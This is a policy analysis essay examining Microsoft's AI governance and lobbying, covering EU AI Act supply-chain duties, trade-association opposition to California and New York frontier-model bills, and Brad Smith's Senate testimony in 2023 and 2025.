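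In September 2026, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* that Microsoft had reorganised its Responsible AI Standard around models, platform services and applications. This could help customers by making it clearer which checks Microsoft has made on a model and which only on its own products. Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) also mentions new tools for customers and an alliance with 18 universities to test AI systems for weaknesses. These are the company's own accounts of what it offers. Until December 2027, when customers first have to meet the high-risk rules, it will be hard to judge whether this help is enough.

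### How far Microsoft must police its customers

Microsoft's January 2025 request to the EU, which Bloomberg Law reported, concerned the banned uses. If the law required developers only to prohibit these uses in their contracts, a supplier could ignore obvious misuse. But requiring Microsoft to prevent every breach would force it to monitor closely what customers do with its models, and many customers would object.

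The EU has since answered the question for one ban. Its 2026 amendments prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. According to the EU's explanation of the ban, a deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to make such material. A provider breaks it by offering a system intended for that purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. If a provider keeps control of its system through a platform, as Microsoft does with its cloud services, the safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse.

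This is a sensible compromise. Microsoft could not rely on its code of conduct alone, but it would not be at fault each time a customer got around good safeguards. The approach would be harder to apply to a ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, because a filter can detect a banned image more easily than it can detect where a customer is using a system.

### Faults the customer cannot see

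Critics of this division of duties object that it leaves customers responsible for faults they can neither inspect nor fix. Their criticism concerns AI supply chains in general, not only Microsoft's. Schnurr cites several observers who concluded that the provider of a high-risk system often cannot comply fully on its own when other companies supply the parts. He also discusses the "accountability horizon", an idea from the researchers Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who studied how little of a supply chain each company in it can see.

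*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) takes the more favourable view that Article 25 makes each company accountable for what it controls and requires the companies to share information. This works well if a fault clearly belongs to one company. But in the hiring example, three companies each control something that might have caused the bias, and none of them can see all the possible causes.

For a customer that is only a deployer, the objection is partly wrong. The Act requires the retailer to monitor the tool, stop using it when something goes wrong and tell the others, but not to repair the model. However, Article 26 leaves deployers' duties under other laws in place. Like the bank in Smith's mortgage example, the retailer has to obey discrimination law whether a clerk or an AI system sorts the applicants. A rejected applicant could still accuse it of discrimination, and it might then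 have to pay for a fault it had no means of finding. Article 25 gives it no right to recover the money from its suppliers.

The software company is in a harder position, because it must show that the tool is accurate while knowing little about the underlying model. Its suppliers can protect trade secrets, and Schnurr notes that they may regard even performance data as sensitive. A small company is also unlikely to negotiate much with Microsoft. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but nobody would have to use them. The problem grows with AI agents that call outside services while they run, since the providers of those services may not know that they are part of a hiring system.

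The best argument for giving customers substantial duties is that only they know how they use a system. This argument follows from Microsoft's 2023 position that a model's harms can depend on the setting. Microsoft cannot know whether the retailer's recruiters treat a ranking as one opinion among several or reject everyone below tenth place. This is a good reason to make the retailer responsible for oversight, but it does not justify withholding what the model's developer knows about bias in the model, which the retailer cannot learn by watching its recruiters.

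Microsoft has accepted part of this. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Hutson and Crampton (2025) acknowledged that information has to move along the supply chain. They also wrote that "pinning down how responsibilities fit together is complex" and promised more work on who should do what.

Schnurr proposes that each company get information from its direct suppliers, who would ask their own suppliers in turn. This is more practical than expecting a small software company to find and contract with everyone involved. He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. That would exempt a web service provider that doesn't know its service is part of a hiring tool, but it could let a large supplier avoid the duty by selling only general-purpose products. Microsoft was among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's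 series, although the views are Schnurr's own.

Schnurr's most useful suggestion is to have a trusted third party verify sensitive information. An independent tester could examine a model for bias and tell the software company whether it passed, without revealing trade secrets. Article 25 does not explicitly provide for this, but he thinks companies could arrange it by contract. He also suggests that suppliers could show this information to regulators. That would be a bigger change, since the Act currently requires suppliers to share it with the company that builds the high-risk system.

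## Whether Microsoft's lobbying matches its stated positions

Critics say that Microsoft supports regulation in general but works to narrow or delay particular laws. The most detailed version of this charge comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying and campaigns against it. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), the group's report on the EU AI Act, says that technology companies weakened safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main AI products, partly through associations and experts they fund.

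The people named in the lobbying described below are mostly Smith, Microsoft's government affairs staff and the heads of trade associations. Cook is not among them, although he had promised customers that Microsoft would lobby for interoperable rules.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the Act in April 2021 regulated AI by its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Within days, Microsoft asked the Commission for a meeting about "the right balance on the regulatory front", according to emails that Schyns obtained. In July, Microsoft's lobbyists talked with the head of the department in charge of the draft about how it might affect start-ups and small companies.

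Microsoft made its main request in public. In *A Balancing Act*, posted six months after the draft Act, the company said it supported the Act's "vision and direction" but wanted duties to fall more on deployers, who put a system to use. It gave the example of a restaurant that uses one text analysis service both to find praise in customer reviews, which is harmless, and to select job applicants, which is not. The supplier often cannot see how the restaurant is using the service. Microsoft therefore wanted the Act to give deployers their own role, with suppliers still responsible for testing and transparency. The final Act does give deployers their own duties.

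In 2022, the EU's national governments began to consider rules for general-purpose models. Microsoft wrote an open letter to the Czech government, which was chairing the talks, saying there was "no need for the AI Act to have a specific section" on these models. It argued that a supplier cannot meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing what a customer will use its tool for. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, also urged the EU to reject the proposed rules.

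Microsoft's argument has some merit, because many duties for high-risk AI only make sense for a particular use. Nobody can test how accurately a model ranks CVs before someone has built a tool that ranks them. But excluding the model altogether would have left the builders of such tools answerable for its faults. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign the BSA's letter, and that the alliance had advised them not to.

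Microsoft was still making a similar case in March 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) quotes minutes of a meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, said Microsoft's ethics staff had pressed her that month for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones.

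Two months later, the Blueprint called for licences for highly capable models. This is hard to reconcile with the March meeting, because a law that regulated only applications would not require a licence for a model that nobody has applied yet. Microsoft may have changed its position, or it may have regarded licences for a few frontier models as separate from the EU's broader rules.

The Parliament then proposed duties for all "foundation models", and Microsoft sent position papers to national governments during the final negotiations in the second half of 2023. It welcomed the Parliament's approach as more targeted than the governments' own, but asked them to:

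- remove references to independent experts;
- exempt models that a developer does not put on the market;
- limit the duty to disclose AI-made content to images, audio and video;
- drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, which it called "disproportionate and burdensome";
- have developers report energy efficiency instead of environmental impact.

A company can support a law and still ask for narrower text, since almost every company that supports a law wants parts of it changed. A better test of consistency is whether Microsoft tried to remove something it had publicly said it wanted.

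The request about images, audio and video passes this test, because the content duty in KY3C covers the same three things. The request about independent experts probably fails it, because the Blueprint called for outside testing and Smith supported audits that September. Microsoft could reply that the Parliament's rule covered many more models than the Blueprint did. That would be a good answer if Microsoft had also asked the EU to keep outside experts for the most capable models. A document showing that it had would largely settle the matter. On copyright, Microsoft had an obvious financial interest, since disclosure would make it easier for owners to find out whether developers had used their work.

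In November 2023, before negotiators had reached a deal, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had mostly succeeded in preventing the requirements it believed foundation models needed. The final Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, including one to publish a summary of the training content. Microsoft had opposed separate duties for these models in 2022.

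### What the meeting counts show

By 16 January 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists on AI. Google had 28 of them, the consumer organisation BEUC 18 and Microsoft 14, according to Schyns, who used the Parliament's data. The true totals are probably higher, because most members did not have to report their meetings.

Later figures show a larger gap between industry and everyone else. Companies and trade associations had 185 of the 277 AI meetings that members recorded in 2023, up to 12 October. They also had 84 of the 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI that year, while civil society groups had 12. Microsoft was again among the companies that met members most often.

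These numbers measure effort but do not show what a company asked for. For example, BEUC, which wants stricter rules, had more meetings than Microsoft in the earlier count. The numbers also cannot prove regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulation so much that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. A legal text that changed because a company asked for the change would be better evidence.

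One such case involves Microsoft, though it concerns energy reporting rather than AI law. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* shows that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association, proposed identical amendments to keep information about individual data centres confidential, and that the Commission copied the amendments into its rules.

### The code of practice and the delay to the Act

The best European evidence in Microsoft's favour is that it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers on how to comply with the Act. In August 2025, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) named Microsoft among dozens of companies that had agreed to follow the code. Gounardes and Bores, two New York legislators promoting their own bill on frontier models, argued that companies that accept such commitments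 in Europe cannot credibly call similar ones unworkable in New York.

Signing the code was voluntary, so it is some evidence that Microsoft acts on its stated positions. It is weaker evidence than support for a new law would be, because the Act's duties bind Microsoft whether or not it signs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had also accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

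The evidence that Microsoft sought to delay the Act is much weaker. In January 2026, the same two groups claimed that the EU's "digital omnibus", which later postponed the high-risk rules, resulted largely from lobbying by big technology companies and their associations. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which invited Microsoft and others to respond, summarises specific allegations against Meta and Google but none against Microsoft. In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), DigitalEurope asked the EU to regulate AI inside products such as machinery through existing product laws, which would help manufacturers more than a cloud company. The EU also had its own reason for the delay, because the technical standards were late. A submission in which Microsoft asked for later dates would change this assessment.

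### State bills and the attempt to block them

The first real test of Microsoft's 2023 proposals in the United States was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test whether the models could help someone cause mass casualties or attack public infrastructure. An early version would also have created a state office to review developers' certifications and accredit auditors. These requirements were closer to the Blueprint than anything Congress had passed, although they did not amount to a licence.

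Microsoft did not support Wiener's California AI bill. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, the company says it has taken no position, and Robyn Hines, its senior director of state government affairs, says it would prefer a federal law but will keep working with Wiener. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) gives a different impression, because it mentions a long letter from Microsoft to lawmakers alongside letters from Meta and Google, which opposed the bill. Both accounts could be right, since a company can criticise parts of a bill without opposing it. The text of the letter would show how strongly Microsoft objected, if at all.

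Microsoft's neutrality is still hard to reconcile with what Smith had told the Senate a year earlier. Wiener said he was only asking companies to do the safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". A preference for federal law is reasonable, because fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. But it commits a company to little when Congress is unlikely to act, and Wiener had no confidence that Congress would. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

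Microsoft did support another California bill that summer, AB 3211, which would have required technology companies to label AI-generated content. TipRanks' *Tech Giants Like Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) Back AI Transparency Bill* reports that Microsoft backed it alongside Adobe and OpenAI. The bill matched the content duty in KY3C, so Microsoft was willing to support a binding state law on at least one of its own proposals. It was also fairly easy for Microsoft to support, because the company was already working on the labeling technology.

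The harshest charge concerns pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill included no federal rules for frontier models to replace state ones, so the ban was very different from the national law Microsoft said it preferred.

Reports differ on how directly Microsoft was involved. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the Financial Times, says that lobbyists for the technology companies pressed the Senate to keep the 10-year bar on state AI regulation. It also says that Chip Pickering, chief executive of the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for the bar on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* attributes the lobbying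 to INCOMPAS and says that none of the four companies would comment. The bar failed that July.

The next month, the BSA opposed Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53. Its letter to the California Assembly lists Microsoft as one of 40 members. The Business Software Alliance (2025) said it shared the bill's goal but wanted a single national law, and several of its objections conflict with Microsoft's own proposals:

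| The BSA's objection to SB 53 | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|
| The bill regulates foundation models as such instead of high-risk uses | Highly capable models need a law of their own (2023) |
| Outside audits are premature, and companies should assess themselves | Outside experts should help test these models before release (2023) |
| The duty to report incidents is vague, and 15 days is too short | Companies should have a legal duty to report incidents (2026) |

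The conflict is only partial. The BSA also said that nobody could measure the bill's "dangerous capabilities", and Microsoft had said that a capability-based definition needed more research. A company can also support incident reporting but object to a 15-day deadline. However, the first two rows show disagreements about principle.

Legislators then weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that amendments to address opponents' concerns had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. These changes are better evidence of influence than the number of meetings, although the BSA was only one of several groups that had objected. The BSA was still registered as an opponent that September, while Microsoft was registered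 as neither a supporter nor an opponent. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that Microsoft and other companies already followed similar practices. Newsom signed the bill that month.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The BSA signed a joint letter against it, which the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that the governor then proposed replacing the text with one almost identical to SB 53. Microsoft's own role is unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) names Alphabet and Meta as the companies that concentrated their spending on such bills.

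Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits. *Show Your Work*, a paper from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that three trade groups opposed the bill, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Microsoft's position on the bill is unclear.

### Whether a trade association speaks for Microsoft

Much of the American case against Microsoft depends on whether lobbying by associations it belongs to counts as its own. Critics can point out that members pay for an association's lobbying and benefit from it, and that a company can use an association to oppose a law without being named. The identical amendments on data centres show that Microsoft and an association have coordinated closely at least once.

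However, the BSA represents 40 companies, and its position on SB 53 may have been a compromise that Microsoft disliked, but Microsoft could have said so. Membership evidently does not stop a company from taking its own position. OpenAI was also a BSA member when the association called outside audits premature in California, and less than a year later OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law that requires them.

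It is therefore fair to hold Microsoft partly responsible for what the BSA and INCOMPAS asked for, but not to treat their letters as statements of its policy. Internal records of who drafted the SB 53 letter would show how much of it was Microsoft's work. More simply, Microsoft could publish a list of where it disagrees with its trade associations.

### Smith before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Smith began his September 2023 Senate testimony with the "critical role legislation must play" in overseeing AI. When he testified again on 8 May 2025, at a hearing on how to win the "AI race", he focused on economic competition with China. In *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked Congress for quicker permits for data centres and power lines, more money for research, access to government data for training AI, and help recruiting half a million electricians over ten years. He also wanted the government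 to lift numerical limits on exports of AI chips to countries such as Poland and India. His written testimony does not mention licences for models, safety brakes or state AI laws.

News reports described the hearing more bluntly. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) says Smith and the other three witnesses pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also says they urged a hands-off approach, but his example of an executive who changed his posture is Sam Altman rather than Smith. Smith's written testimony supports a milder criticism, that he left out his earlier proposals without withdrawing them.

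In 2025 Smith supported rules that set security standards for data centres with advanced chips, much as one of those proposals, the Blueprint's data-centre licence, would have done. The main purpose had changed since 2023, from keeping control of dangerous models to preventing chips and advanced AI services from reaching China.

Microsoft's defenders can say that Smith was answering a different question in 2025. In 2023 he appeared before two senators who had written a framework for regulating AI. By 2025 a new president wanted fewer rules, and the committee had asked about competition. A company that wants results will ask for what a government might grant. This explanation is plausible, but accepting it means accepting much of the critics' point, because if Microsoft asks for regulation mainly when legislators already favour it, its support does little to bring regulation about.

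Smith called for binding rules in a BBC interview in October 2026, which makes a permanent reversal unlikely. Donald Trump was still president then, so the change of government cannot fully explain why Smith had left such ideas out in 2025. Growing evidence that AI agents misbehave may have made these ideas seem more urgent, or easier to win support for.

A broadcast interview cannot show what Microsoft's lobbyists ask for. The company's position on a specific federal bill would be much better evidence, and it has had chances to take one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft framework from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised as too weak. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group CCIA was still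 campaigning for a single national rulebook in November. It is unclear what Microsoft wants from either effort. If it asked Congress to require approval of frontier models before release, as Smith has proposed, its lobbying would match his public position. The critics would have a much stronger case if it supported pre-emption without any such requirement.
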